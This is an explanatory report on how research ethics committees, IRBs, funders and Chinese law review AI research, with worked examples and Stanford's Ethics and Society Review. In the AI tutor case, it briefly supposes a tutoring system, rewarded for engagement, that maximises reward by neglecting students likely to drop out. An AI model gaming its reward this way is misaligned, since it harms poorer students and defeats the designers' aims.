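# Ethical Review of AI Research and Proposals to Share Responsibility for It

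## How research ethics review works and why much AI research falls outside it

In research ethics review, a committee examines a study before it starts and can approve it, ask for changes or refuse it. Most countries call this body a research ethics committee; in the United States it is an institutional review board (IRB). Its main task is to protect the people whom the researchers will question, observe, treat or describe in their data.

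Research on artificial intelligence (AI) fits this arrangement badly. A team that trains a model on material from the internet may never deal with a participant, yet the model can harm people who had no part in the work, such as patients it ranks or passers-by it recognises. Ethicists and computer scientists disagree about the remedy. Some want stronger committees with a wider remit. Others would make researchers reflect on possible harms before they receive funding or publish, rely on researchers' own sense of responsibility, or build AI tools to help. Still others think committees already review too much. Current American rules expressly limit what committees may examine.

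### Why the committees exist

Modern ethics review grew out of abuses in medicine. The trials of Nazi doctors after the Second World War produced the Nuremberg Code, whose standards for experiments on people became a model for many later codes. In the United States the decisive case was a study of untreated syphilis that the Public Health Service began in 1932 with the Tuskegee Institute in Alabama. According to *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline*, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the researchers enrolled 600 Black men, 399 of whom had syphilis. They did not obtain informed consent, and they told the men they were being treated for "bad blood", a local name for several ailments. By 1943 penicillin was the treatment of choice for syphilis, but the researchers did not offer it. The study ran until 1972, when the Associated Press reported it and an advisory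 panel found it "ethically unjustified".

Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974, which created a national commission to identify the principles that should govern research on people. The commission's Belmont Report of 18 April 1979, available in full as HHS's *Read the Belmont Report* from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), rests on three principles:

- Respect for persons means treating people as capable of deciding for themselves, and protecting those who are not. The duty to obtain informed consent follows from it.
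- Beneficence is the obligation to avoid harm and to make possible benefits as large, and possible harms as small, as the research allows. It leads to a systematic assessment of risks and benefits.
- Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gains from it, and so governs the selection of subjects. The commission cited Tuskegee here, where poor rural Black men carried the burden of research into a disease that was by no means confined to them.

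The commission wrote that risks and benefits may also affect subjects' families and "society at large", although it gave special weight to the immediate subject. Investigators and their institutions were to consider a particular project's risks in advance, while "members of the larger society" were to recognise the longer-term risks of new knowledge. The regulations that followed made IRBs responsible for the risks of individual projects but assigned no one responsibility for the longer-term risks.

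Those regulations are known as the Common Rule (title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations, part 46, subpart A). HHS and 15 other federal departments and agencies adopted it in 1991 and changed it little until a major revision in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). Researchers have had to comply with the revised version since January 2019.

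### Who must follow the Common Rule

Under section 46.101 of HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), the Common Rule applies to research with human subjects that a participating federal department conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. A university that takes federal money for such research must promise in writing to comply. Before each non-exempt study begins, it must also certify that an IRB has approved the work. A company that experiments on its own users with its own money has no such duty unless another regulator's rules apply.

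Universities can extend the rule to research without federal funding, either in full or in a looser form. Under the University of Nevada, Reno's *DHHS Regulations* (2026), the IRB applies the federal criteria to federally supported or regulated research, but may adapt them for other research that poses only minimal risk. Two identical minimal-risk AI projects on one campus can therefore face different requirements if only one is federally funded.

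### One protocol from submission to amendment

Suppose a university team with a federal grant wants to know whether people trust chatbots too readily. Two hundred adults will spend fifteen minutes on a budgeting puzzle with help from a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and can answer questions and write. They will then rate its advice.

*Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual routine at Stanford University. The team first submits a protocol to the IRB, often by a monthly deadline. The protocol sets out the research design, every procedure that participants will follow and any material they will see. Until the IRB approves it, the team may not collect data or spend the grant on paying participants.

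The institution then has to decide whether the project is human subjects research. The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A university office that tries out a chatbot only to decide whether to buy it falls outside that definition. A human subject is a living individual who meets either of two conditions. The first is that the investigator obtains information through intervention or interaction with the person and uses or analyses it. The second is that the investigator obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates "identifiable private information" about the person. Both conditions have a counterpart for biological specimens such as blood and tissue. The puzzle study clearly meets the first condition, since the team manipulates what the participants experience and records their answers.

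Section 46.104 exempts eight categories of research from most of the rule's requirements. One covers "benign behavioral interventions" with adults who agree in advance. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless and not physically invasive, with no significant lasting effect and nothing the investigator would expect subjects to find offensive or embarrassing. The rule's examples include playing an online game and solving puzzles under noise. The team must also record answers without identifying participants, collect only answers whose disclosure could not damage them, or accept a limited IRB review of its privacy safeguards. The chatbot study probably qualifies. It would lose the exemption if the chatbot secretly gave bad advice, unless participants had agreed beforehand that the study might mislead them.

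The study would also lose the exemption if the team enrolled sixteen-year-olds, because the category covers only adults. An IRB would then have to review the protocol by one of two routes. In expedited review, the chair or an experienced member decides alone. This route is open to studies on a list kept by HHS, unless the reviewer judges that they carry more than minimal risk, meaning more risk than daily life or routine physical and psychological tests. An expedited reviewer can approve a study or demand changes but cannot reject it. All other non-exempt studies go to a meeting of the full board, which has at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one from outside the institution. A majority of the members present must vote in favour. Rejection is rare, according to Bernstein and colleagues.

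Reviewers apply the criteria in section 46.111 whichever route the protocol takes. Risks to subjects must be as small as sound design permits, and reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge sought. Selection of subjects must be equitable. The team must obtain and document consent, unless the IRB waives this, and where appropriate it must monitor the data for safety and protect privacy. Vulnerable subjects need additional safeguards.

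Once an IRB approves a protocol, the team must follow it. If the team wants to switch to a newer LLM partway through the study, it must report the change and wait for the IRB's approval. It can go ahead without waiting only if the change removes an immediate hazard to subjects. A single reviewer can approve a minor change. Studies reviewed by the full board must also be reviewed again at least once a year until only data analysis or routine clinical follow-up remains. This process suits protocols that change slowly, but Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics Review of AI research*, report that participants at a March 2024 workshop at the University of Oxford worried that the best AI technique for a study might change between approval and the first day of work.

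### What an IRB must leave aside

Under the risk criterion, section 46.111(a)(2), IRBs should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained", such as the research's possible effect on public policy, among the risks they weigh. This exclusion matters more for AI research than any other part of the criterion.

Under this wording, an IRB may not count harmful later uses of the expected knowledge against a study, but it may count the importance of that knowledge in the study's favour, and the importance often lies in what people will later do with it. For example, a board that reviews research on detecting depression from typing patterns can credit the prospect of earlier diagnosis, but should set aside the prospect that employers will screen job applicants with the same method.

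The scope of the exclusion is open to some argument. *Looking Beyond the IRB* (Waeiss, Levi and colleagues, 2025), an editorial in the *American Journal of Bioethics*, treats it as a prohibition on weighing any downstream consequence, including harm to groups. The exclusion's wording is narrower. It covers only long-range effects of applying knowledge, and a study could harm bystanders while it is still running. But the criterion concerns "risks to subjects", so it gives reviewers little basis for considering bystanders even without the exclusion. The rule also requires institutions to promptly report unanticipated problems that involve risks "to subjects or others", but that duty arises once something has gone wrong.

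The sentence remains in force. The online federal code (eCFR, *Title 45*) still listed all the sections of the Common Rule on 9 July 2026, and the University of Nevada, Reno repeated the exclusion in a policy it updated on 31 August. The Food and Drug Administration's separate rule for clinical investigations contains the same sentence, as the legal website FindLaw shows. HHS is considering revising the Common Rule, but the changes it names in its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* concern clearer terms, wider exemptions and easier protocol changes.

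The exclusion matters only for studies that reach an IRB's criteria, and much AI research never gets that far.

### Three AI studies and where they leave review

In a first example, a federally funded team downloads two million photographs of faces from public web pages and trains a model to recognise the same person in different pictures. The team has not interacted with the people photographed or changed their surroundings, so they are human subjects only if the pictures are identifiable private information. A face may well identify someone, but information is private only if it concerns behaviour that people could reasonably expect nobody to observe or record, or if they supplied it for a specific purpose and could reasonably expect that it would not become public. Pictures that people post for anyone to see meet neither condition. An IRB would normally conclude that the project has no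 human subjects and end its review there. Paying workers to label the pictures does not change this, as long as the team studies the pictures and gathers no information about the workers.

A stricter board might reply that some of the people in the photographs never agreed to have them posted. The project would still fall outside review, because one exemption covers secondary research on identifiable private information that is publicly available.

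The best argument for reviewing a face recognition project as human subjects research rests on the word "generate" in the Common Rule's definition. A model that names strangers in a crowd arguably generates identifiable private information that was never public. The drafters of the rule's 2017 revision foresaw this kind of case and required agencies to assess regularly, with experts, which techniques generate such information and to list them. At least at Stanford, however, Bernstein and colleagues report that IRBs do not regard a project about an algorithm as human subjects research, so nobody has to ask what the model is for. Their example is a completely unbiased face recognition system that an authoritarian state uses to track down dissidents.

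Hospital records are clearly private, so whether research on them involves human subjects depends on whether the patients can be readily identified. Suppose a hospital removes names, addresses and record numbers from 300,000 files and gives the files to a team that wants to predict which patients will need extra care. If the team cannot readily work out who the patients are, the information is not identifiable and the research involves no human subjects. The Congressional Research Service confirms that research on such data remains outside the rule.

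If the hospital instead hands over complete files and the team removes the identifiers itself, the team has obtained identifiable private information and the patients are human subjects. The project is still exempt if the team records the data without identifiers, does not contact the patients and does not try to re-identify them. A separate exemption covers research use of health information already regulated by the medical privacy rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). Those rules generally require researchers to get each patient's authorisation, or a waiver of it from an IRB or a privacy board. A board may therefore still consider the project, but on a question of privacy.

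Only a less common version stays in full view of an IRB: a team outside HIPAA, say, that must keep the names in order to link each patient to new records for years. Asking every patient for consent may be impossible, and the IRB can waive consent if it finds that

- the research poses no more than minimal risk to the subjects;
- the team could not practicably do the research without the waiver;
- the team could not practicably do it with data that lacked identifiers;
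- the waiver will not harm the subjects' rights and welfare; and
- subjects will receive further information afterwards, where that is appropriate.

Whether data counts as identifiable depends on how readily a person can be identified from it, and the Congressional Research Service notes a concern among commentators that AI is making it easier to re-identify data that once counted as anonymous. It also raises as an issue for policymakers whether the Common Rule protects people well enough when researchers use their identifiable information to develop AI. Stronger privacy rules would still miss harms to people outside the study. Waeiss and colleagues give the example of biased health care models that worsen unequal access to treatment. A patient harmed in this way may have no record in the training data, and so would not be a research subject.

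The outcome is different for a study in which a chatbot tries to persuade forum users. For example, a team might open accounts on a public discussion forum and have an LLM write replies meant to change people's minds about rent control. The team would count how many users say they have changed their view, without telling them that an LLM wrote the replies.

The study falls under review even though the forum is public and its users go by pseudonyms, because information that researchers obtain through interaction or intervention need not be private or identifiable. Communicating with a subject counts as interaction. If the team objected that a program did the communicating, the study would still be an intervention, because the team manipulates the users' environment for research.

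The exemptions do not apply either. The exemption for observing public behaviour covers only research limited to observation, surveys, interviews and educational tests, and this team does more than observe. The exemption for benign interventions requires adult subjects who have agreed in advance to the intervention and to any deception. The forum users have not agreed to anything, and the team cannot tell which of them are adults. The protocol therefore goes to an IRB.

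Consent is likely to be the hardest issue for the board. Warning users beforehand would spoil the experiment, so the team will ask for a waiver of consent, and the board must decide whether covert persuasion on this topic poses minimal risk and leaves users' rights intact. The Belmont Report is stricter than the waiver conditions might suggest. It allows incomplete disclosure only if the research needs it, any undisclosed risks are minimal, and there is an adequate plan to debrief subjects where appropriate. The board could require the team to avoid forums about illness or self-harm and to tell users afterwards what happened. If the team later decided to guess each user's age and politics from old posts and tailor its arguments to them, it would have to return to the IRB first.

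If this closely examined study succeeds, its results will help anyone who wants to sway large numbers of strangers. Yet under section 46.111(a)(2), the IRB should not count this among the study's risks, because it is a long-range effect of applying the knowledge.

### Committees in the United Kingdom and the European Union

Waeiss and colleagues write, in passing, that the United States is the only country where ethics committees may not consider the downstream consequences of research. Three of the paper's four authors, Waeiss, Levi and Magnus, helped design a Stanford review process meant to fill that gap in American review. The paper's claim is consistent with Kerasidou and colleagues' description of British committees, which weigh the risks to participants against possible benefits to society and future generations. British committees also consider the social value of the research and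 burdens on other stakeholders, such as local systems.

At Oxford, a central committee sets policy and delegates the review of applications to divisional and departmental committees. A small group, often the chair and the secretariat, handles low-risk protocols. The full committee reviews higher-risk ones, such as those involving vulnerable participants, deception or possible harm. An Oxford committee reviewing the forum chatbot study could discuss what others might do with the results, a question an American board should leave aside.

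The European Research Council, which funds research across the EU, has its own ethics process, according to Waeiss and colleagues. For projects with complex ethical issues, the measures that researchers promise to take against harm become part of the grant contract. An IRB's conditions, by contrast, concern the protection of subjects.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 does not close this gap. Its obligations fall mainly on those who develop and use AI systems, and Kerasidou and colleagues note that it "does not directly cover scientific research", although it will affect researchers who need to test tools in real settings. The United Kingdom has no equivalent statute and relies on voluntary guidelines and existing regulators. Many committees and AI researchers have turned to data protection law for guidance instead. In a 2022 report quoted by Kerasidou and colleagues, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a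 British research body, warned that this risks reducing questions of AI ethics to "narrower issues of data governance". In the photograph study, for example, a team could store its two million faces with perfect security and still build a tool for tracking dissidents. British and European committees can raise that objection, but Kerasidou and colleagues find it far from obvious how a committee should evaluate an AI model's wider social impact.

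## The case for stronger and wider ethics committees

Research ethics committees can already stop or change a study before it starts, a power that a new body would have to acquire. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022), many journals and conferences also reject research that has failed such a review.

The alternatives tend to be either optional or too late. Levi, Bernstein and Waeiss (2022), in *Broadening the Ethical Scope*, point out that checklists and drop-in sessions reach only the researchers who choose to use them, and that ethics requirements for conference papers take effect when the work is nearly over. They argue that universities need processes that apply to everyone and begin early to change how a whole field behaves. They use this argument to support Stanford's review process, but ethics committees already meet both conditions for the research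 within their remit.

The weak point of ethics committees is their remit, which in the United States leaves out AI projects without human subjects and much privately funded work. Levi and colleagues note that private money pays for most machine learning in medicine. Some supporters of committees therefore want to equip them to judge the AI protocols they already receive, while others want them to review more projects or consider more kinds of harm.

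### Oxford's review of its own process

Few universities have published an account of how they adapted ethics review to AI. The University of Oxford began this work in 2023, because more and more projects used AI or aimed to build it. Its central committee read existing guidelines and heard outside speakers, then ran a half-day workshop in March 2024 with a university network on trustworthy AI in health and care. Four committee members and four researchers who had applied for approval opened the discussion by describing what worked and what did not. Kerasidou and colleagues, who all took part, published the results in December 2025.

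They concluded that AI does not, at this stage, need its own ethical framework. Researchers who use AI owe the people they study the same protection as any other researchers do, and carry the same responsibilities. The most serious challenge to this view came from systems that learn by themselves and produce results that researchers cannot explain. If such a system causes harm, it may be unclear who is responsible. Some participants replied that researchers accept responsibility for that uncertainty when they decide to use AI, so existing standards of accountability still apply. This identifies whom to hold responsible, but it does not help a committee foresee what the system will do.

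The workshop's criticisms were about procedure and led to seven recommendations. The table combines two of these, which were to try rolling review and then evaluate it. Rolling review means reviewing a project repeatedly while it is under way instead of approving it once at the start.

| Recommendation | Oxford's position in December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Set criteria for high-risk and low-risk AI research, and update them periodically | No decision reported |
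| Create a specialist panel from several disciplines to advise committees | Setting it up |
| Train committee members in the use and development of AI | Considering how to do so |
| Work with researchers and patient groups on clear explanations of AI for participants | No decision reported |
| Keep a register of studies that develop or use AI | Setting it up |
| Try out and evaluate rolling review | Monitoring applications to see whether it would help |

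The risk criteria affect the workload most because they determine which protocols go to a full committee. Some participants feared that committees would treat every AI project as high-risk. They contrasted a new diagnostic tool, where AI is central, with a project that uses an AI model to turn its findings into art. The method matters too. In adversarial learning, researchers feed a system malicious data to expose its weaknesses and make it more robust. One analysis discussed at the workshop found that this method might be justified for face recognition but not for medical AI.

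The register would show committees which kinds of study they receive, how they decide on them and which problems recur. Rolling review would catch changes that a single approval misses, although Oxford's amendments and annual reports may already do this. All these measures are smaller and would cost less than building a new institution. The evidence for them is limited, since the workshop collected opinions from people inside the system and did not test how well committees judged actual protocols.

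### What the Ada Lovelace Institute and WHO would add

The Ada Lovelace Institute had reached a more critical view in December 2022, after a literature review, workshops with 42 people from public and private research institutions, and eight interviews. It considered the traditional principles a poor fit for AI because they are based on a researcher dealing with a patient, whereas AI researchers often handle data about people they will never meet. The institute wanted national research bodies to develop new principles, which it called "Belmont 2.0" after the 1979 American report.

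This disagreement with Oxford matters less in Britain, where committees can already consider a study's social value, than it would in the United States, where guidance cannot override the rule against considering long-range effects.

On practical matters the institute and Oxford are closer. The institute also recommended training and a wider mix of expertise, and proposed several stages of review for high-risk projects, for example at data collection and again at publication. With the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, it wrote six mock research proposals on which committee members could practise. It went further than Oxford in asking committees to

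- require impact statements, in which researchers describe the possible effects of their work on society; and
- include the views of people whom the research will eventually affect.

It also urged institutions and funders to pay committee members, and urged companies to be more open about how their internal committees reach decisions.

The World Health Organization (WHO) has since taken up the same problem for medicine. Its *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026) contains two cases that show how far committees can go when the law allows it. In one, researchers wanted to train a diagnostic tool on 25,000 microscope images of bacteria and fungi with no patient identities attached. The committee asked how the team would keep the tool out of clinical decisions during the study and what safety standards should apply to it later. WHO adds that the committee could also have asked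 whether the tool would work for all patients, how the university would sell it and keep it accessible, and how doctors would avoid trusting it too much.

In the other case, a team planned to use data from 400 dead people to build a model that reconstructs a face from DNA. The committee did ask about future uses and plans to sell the technology. A committee can ask both questions without a new ethical theory, and the answers could reveal a use the team had not considered.

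To make such questions routine, WHO suggests that committees require three kinds of assessment from researchers. A risk assessment would classify the project and justify the classification. Impact assessments would cover matters such as bias, unequal access, and the carbon the technology would emit and the water it would use if health systems adopted it widely. A data assessment would include the results of any tests for bias.

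Another suggestion is that committees include a representative of patients or of crowd workers, the people who label data for AI systems through online platforms. A country with little AI health research could set up one specialised national committee or share a regional one. Governments should check that companies' in-house committees exercise independent judgement. WHO also wants committees to stay involved after approval, because problems often surface during a study, for example when researchers find a new use for a data set. Committees are supposed to review ongoing studies at regular intervals, but WHO finds that they often fail to do so because they lack resources.

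WHO's expert group declined to give ethics committees the whole task of overseeing AI research, writing that they "cannot be a catch-all solution" and that a wider mandate might overwhelm them. It would involve them once a project is likely to include human participants, and leave much of the rest to funders, journals, regulators and data access committees. WHO regards ethics committee review as indispensable, but its report makes a stronger case for equipping committees than for greatly widening their remit.

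### Group harm and the Common Rule

Chapman, Quinn and Natri (2025), in *Consideration and Disclosure of Group Risks in Genomics and Other Data-Centric Research*, argue that the legal limits on what an IRB may weigh should be reconsidered. They are concerned about group harm, meaning harm to members of a group, including those who took no part in the study. They discuss a 2019 genetic study of same-sex sexual behaviour, whose results could harm gay and bisexual people who never gave a DNA sample. Many people who give samples sign a broad consent to future research, and may not expect their DNA to be used in a study of this kind.

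The article identifies three parts of the Common Rule that should be reconsidered. IRBs would systematically consider harm to groups when weighing risks and benefits. Researchers would tell participants about such harm during the consent process. The conditions for waiving consent would also account for group interests, which matters for studies of existing records because researchers often seek waivers for them.

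The exclusion of long-range effects was contested from the beginning. Chapman and colleagues recount that the national commission of the 1970s debated intensively whether IRBs should consider risks that arise from a study's results, and decided against it. One presumed reason was that social risks should not stand in the way of science. Yet American IRBs already take communities into account in one setting. Researchers may sometimes enrol emergency patients who cannot consent, provided they tell the community about the study and invite comments, which the IRB must consider. This precedent is good evidence that IRBs can deal with communities as well as individuals.

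It is less helpful for AI, where the affected group may have no meeting place or spokesperson and may not know that it is a group. Chapman and colleagues acknowledge that regulators would also have to define "minimal risk" for groups, and they call for public discussion and further research before any change to the rules. The article drew 15 commentaries. The reply to them is titled *Wanted, but Elusive* (2025), referring to clear solutions for group harm. Waeiss and colleagues share the concern but would place the responsibility on researchers.

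Even if this proposal succeeded completely, its new criteria would help only when a project reaches an IRB, and a face recognition model trained on public photographs still would not. To close this large gap, regulators would also have to change which projects need review. The Indian Council of Medical Research has done this for health data. According to WHO, it requires ethics review when researchers use health data sets or reuse medical records, including in some cases that American rules exempt.

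### Ethics review by law in China

China is the main example of a country that has widened both the range of projects under review and the range of harms that reviewers weigh. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* traces the system to a 2022 policy on the ethics of science and technology and to 2023 trial measures for ethics review. The 2023 measures gave institutions primary responsibility for reviewing their own work.

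China then drafted rules specific to AI. The August 2025 draft, which Georgetown University's research centre CSET published in English as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, covered technology companies as well as universities. Any organisation that created AI algorithms, models or systems would have to set up an ethics committee or hire an outside one. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other agencies adopted the final trial version on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China*, and published it in early April.

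The measures apply to AI research and development that may endanger human rights, public safety, health or the environment, according to CADE's *China introduces trial ethics rules for AI research and development*. Review therefore depends on a project's possible effects, whereas under the Common Rule it depends on the presence of a human subject. The face recognition project could need review under the measures. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reports that reviewers examine human well-being, fairness, whether people can control and trust the system, and how developers chose the training data. They also consider the project's social value and its contribution to sustainable development, according to GMT8 Press's English translation of the text.

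An explanation of the measures in China Electronics News sets out the procedure. The organisation's own committee, or a service centre that it commissions, reviews the project first. Three kinds of development then need a further review by outside experts:

- systems that merge human and machine and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- models and applications that can mobilise public opinion or steer social attitudes; and
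- highly autonomous decision systems for settings that carry risks to safety or health.

State-owned companies under the central government apply to the ministry responsible for them, and most other organisations apply to local authorities. The experts check whether the first review followed the rules and reached a reasonable opinion, and they report within 30 days. The committee or service centre then makes the final decision in light of their findings. It must follow up on the project, generally at least every six months, and restart the review if the ethical risks change substantially. For these projects, Chinese law already requires a form of the rolling review that Oxford is still considering.

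The system answers two common doubts about committees, since companies can come under compulsory review and a small firm without a committee can use a service centre. It also shows a danger in asking reviewers to protect society, because someone has to decide what society needs protection from. CSET describes the draft's aims as protecting human lives and preventing harm to the "Communist Party-led social order". A category for systems that mobilise public opinion could cover both a tool for spreading disinformation and one that helps citizens organise a protest. Committees with a wide mandate need protection from political direction, and reviewers inside the organisation that wants to build the AI system are poorly placed to provide it.

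How the measures work in practice is still unsettled. To find workable ways of carrying out the reviews, the ministry launched a pilot programme in May 2026 in provinces that host national zones for AI innovation (Xinhua, *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services*, 2026).

### Energy use and the limits of committee judgement

Some harms may be hard for any committee to judge, however wide its mandate. One proposal at the Oxford workshop was that each AI project should show measurable value in proportion to the energy it uses, but the participants ran into difficulties with this. Researchers do not always know how much energy their work will need. A cancer project can justify heavy use more easily than a project in art or education, and it was unclear who could fairly compare them. There was also no guidance on whether the question belonged at the ethics stage or the funding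 stage.

None of the seven recommendations deals with energy. Kerasidou and colleagues write that energy and the wider social effects of AI, particularly generative AI, were "less easily actioned" than the rest. They suggest that bodies attached to funders, data banks and regulators of new technology might be better placed to judge these issues.

Gold and Purves take the opposite view in *Pushing the Limits* (June 2026). They argue that environmental questions belong in ethics review and that committees lack only clear criteria. The two, both ethics reviewers at University College London, examined the public policies of 24 research-intensive British universities and found research ethics policies for 22. Thirteen of these mentioned the environment, but often in general terms such as "impact", which do little to help a researcher judge whether a project needs review.

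Gold and Purves propose four yes-or-no questions, and a "yes" to any of them would bring a project under review. Does the project need specialist hardware, such as the graphics processors used to train AI? Does it use cloud computing for scale or convenience? Do its algorithms need more computing power or storage than ordinary desktop software? Does it rely on services that do any of these things, such as LLMs? Gold and Purves avoid a numerical threshold like the one in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took at least 10^25 calculations. They point out that a model just below such a threshold differs little from one just above it.

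Reviewers would then apply seven criteria. Has the applicant

1. kept the volume of data to a minimum;
2. shown that a simpler or non-computing method would not do;
3. justified where and for how long the data will be stored;
4. planned to use no more computing than the research needs;
5. accounted for the impact of outside services;
6. estimated the carbon cost; and
7. reused existing equipment where possible?

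Researchers would prepare by filling in a grid. For each of the first five criteria and the last, they mark whether the project will increase, reduce or leave unchanged things such as the growth of computing infrastructure and the disposal of equipment. They do this for the present and for five and ten years ahead. They then change every increase to "no change" and ask whether the project would still be possible and its results still useful. The proposal's invented example is a programming tool that relies on commercial LLMs, for which infrastructure grows during the project and for years afterwards. A team that could not do without this growth would have to defend it openly.

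The scheme solves part of Oxford's problem. A reviewer with no knowledge of climate science can see whether a team has estimated its emissions or considered a smaller model, and can send back the application if the team has done neither. The reviewer still has to decide whether an art project justifies its electricity use, because Gold and Purves leave the final balance to individual judgement. Committees make comparable judgements when they weigh a participant's discomfort against the value of knowledge, but that burden falls directly on the participant. One project's emissions add only a tiny amount to a worldwide harm, so almost any single project looks acceptable.

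The four questions would also send a very wide range of research to ethics review. A historian who asks a chatbot to summarise old letters would answer "yes" to the last one and need review. Participants at Oxford worried about this kind of disproportionate scrutiny. Gold and Purves accept that only practice can show whether their thresholds are too strict or too lax, and they have yet to pilot the scheme. They also warn that researchers may ignore criteria they consider unrealistic.

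English law adds a complication. The Higher Education (Freedom of Speech) Act 2023 placed new duties on universities, and guidance from the regulator, the Office for Students, suggests that ethics committees should consider only ethical issues and impose no requirements about research quality. A committee that asked for a simpler method or a smaller data set might appear to be judging quality. Gold and Purves reply that ethics and quality are hard to separate, since a badly designed study wastes resources, and they fear that the guidance will make reviewers reluctant to raise legitimate concerns. A university could reduce the risk by naming environmental harm as an ethical issue in its ethics policy.

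Committees could therefore reasonably ask researchers to avoid waste. Funders are better placed to compare the worth of projects in different fields, because they already do so whenever they award a grant, and they can refuse to pay for the computing.

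## The case for ethical reflection as a condition of funding or publication

Before releasing a grant, a funder can require every team to describe how its project might harm society and what the team will do about it. A conference can set a similar condition for publishing a paper. Both schemes rely on ethical reflection, in which researchers identify the possible harms of their own study and change the study in response. Neither scheme requires a change to the Common Rule. Both cover projects without human subjects, because a team that studies only algorithms still needs money and wants to publish.

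A requirement also reaches researchers who would ignore a voluntary scheme, as Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI, 2024) argued in a letter to the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major American research funder. Bernstein and colleagues add that awarding a grant is one of the few times universities have leverage over AI researchers.

### How Stanford's review works

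Stanford set up its Ethics and Society Review (ESR) in 2020 in partnership with HAI, which runs one competition for a few large grants and another for many small "seed" grants. HAI agreed to withhold each project's funding until the ESR process was complete.

Applicants send in a statement of about one page with their proposal. In the first part, they describe the project's main risks to the society the research is aimed at, to vulnerable groups within that society, and to the rest of the world. In the second part, they state principles that researchers in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and translate the principles into design decisions for their project. Bernstein and colleagues give the example of a health care algorithm that might be biased against Black patients. The principle could be that researchers should audit all such algorithms for under-represented groups. The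 team would then describe how it will collect the data for an audit.

The organisers added the second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely. Almost any team can do that without committing to anything. Having to name a design decision makes applicants take the harm seriously enough to plan for it.

Other applicants wrote about risks that were the IRB's responsibility, such as how to stop an assistive robot from hurting people in laboratory tests. Later instructions, in Stanford Ethics and Society Review's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, tell teams to leave participants' safety, privacy and pay to the IRB. The ESR reviews what could happen after the research leaves the lab, for instance when a company sells the result or a government bases a policy on it. The instructions also list common risks, each with a sample principle and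 a sample commitment. For example, employers or authoritarian governments might use a new sensing method for surveillance. The principle is that the people being sensed should have control, and the commitment is to run the algorithm on the user's own device and keep the data there.

HAI first reviews the proposals for academic merit and forwards only those it wants to fund, so the ESR doesn't discuss projects that will never start. At least two panellists then read each proposal, one who knows the broad field and one who brings a different perspective. The panel has included computer scientists, doctors, philosophers, historians and anthropologists.

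Each panellist scores the project from 1 ("no concern") to 5 ("very concerned") and comments on its ethical challenges and possible harms, whether the team has found principles or strategies for dealing with them, and whether it has built these into the research design. The researchers see the comments but not the score, which the chairs use to pick the most worrying projects for discussion at a panel meeting. After the meeting, the panel recommends some projects for funding straight away and asks the other teams to respond.

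The panellists' first comments are anonymous and the chairs handle later exchanges, so that panellists can avoid conflict with colleagues over grants. The discussion may continue by email or in a meeting. The process takes one to two weeks, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*. The team's replies, including any commitments, are added in writing to its original statement.

Finally, the ESR sends HAI a recommendation. It can advise against funding, but only as a last resort, and HAI makes the decision. If the panel and the researchers cannot agree, the case goes to HAI's leadership. The ESR's influence therefore depends on a funder that is willing to listen. After the award, the researchers' annual report to the funder is a chance to look at the project again.

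The organisers want panellists to coach researchers. Bernstein and colleagues admit that academics tend to act as reviewers instead, and that the panel disagreed about how readily to criticise a project or recommend rejection. The panel also debated when a weak method becomes an ethical problem. Sociologists generally linked the two, because wrong conclusions can lead to bad public policy.

### A grant for AI tutors

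One of the first large proposals came from six faculty members in computer science, education and psychology. They wanted to build new AI tutoring systems and test them online and in schools. In their ESR statement, they promised tools that would "force-multiply teachers", with fully autonomous teaching only where no human was available.

The panel first asked what in the design would make the system more useful as an aid to teachers than as a substitute, since schools might use the research to justify replacing them. The team cited research that put teaching among the jobs AI was least likely to displace. It also committed to designing the systems on the assumption that a teacher would be in the room with the student. This commitment is the more valuable part of the answer, because the cited research dates from before LLM chatbots came into wide use.

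The panellists were also concerned that a system trained on data from well-resourced students might work best for those who needed it least. The team put a member who specialises in inclusive education for marginalised communities in charge of this part of the work, and promised to test whether the system worked equally well when transferred to different groups.

The last question was what the system would learn to do. If its designers rewarded it for keeping students engaged over a long period, it could earn the most reward by concentrating on students who are likely to stay whatever happens and neglecting those, often from poorer families, who drop out at high rates. This could happen without anyone telling it to discriminate. The team replied that finding a way around this problem was one of the aims of the research, and committed to working with experts in educational equity throughout.

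The panel accepted all three answers, though the commitments are not equally strong. Anyone can check whether the finished system needs a teacher in the room, and outsiders can examine the results of transfer tests. It is much harder to hold a team to a promise to consult experts, and that promise does not specify what the system will learn.

In another case, a seed grant for sensing stress at work, the panel accepted a weaker commitment. The researchers recognised that oppressive employers might misuse the technology, but said only that they would take privacy seriously. When the panel asked for specific design features, the team explained how it would protect its own data but did not address what others might do with a commercial version. The team eventually agreed to explain the privacy features and their importance in every paper from the project. The ESR judged this commitment, together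 with the discussions, appropriate to the level of risk. The explanations might influence other researchers, but an employer who wants to monitor staff can ignore them.

### Growth and reach

In its first year the ESR reviewed 41 proposals. It asked all six large projects and ten of the 35 seed projects to respond to its comments, and eventually supported all 41. For 26 of the seed projects, panellists raised at least one risk that the researchers had not mentioned. The lack of rejections could mean that coaching works or that the standard is low, and these figures don't show which.

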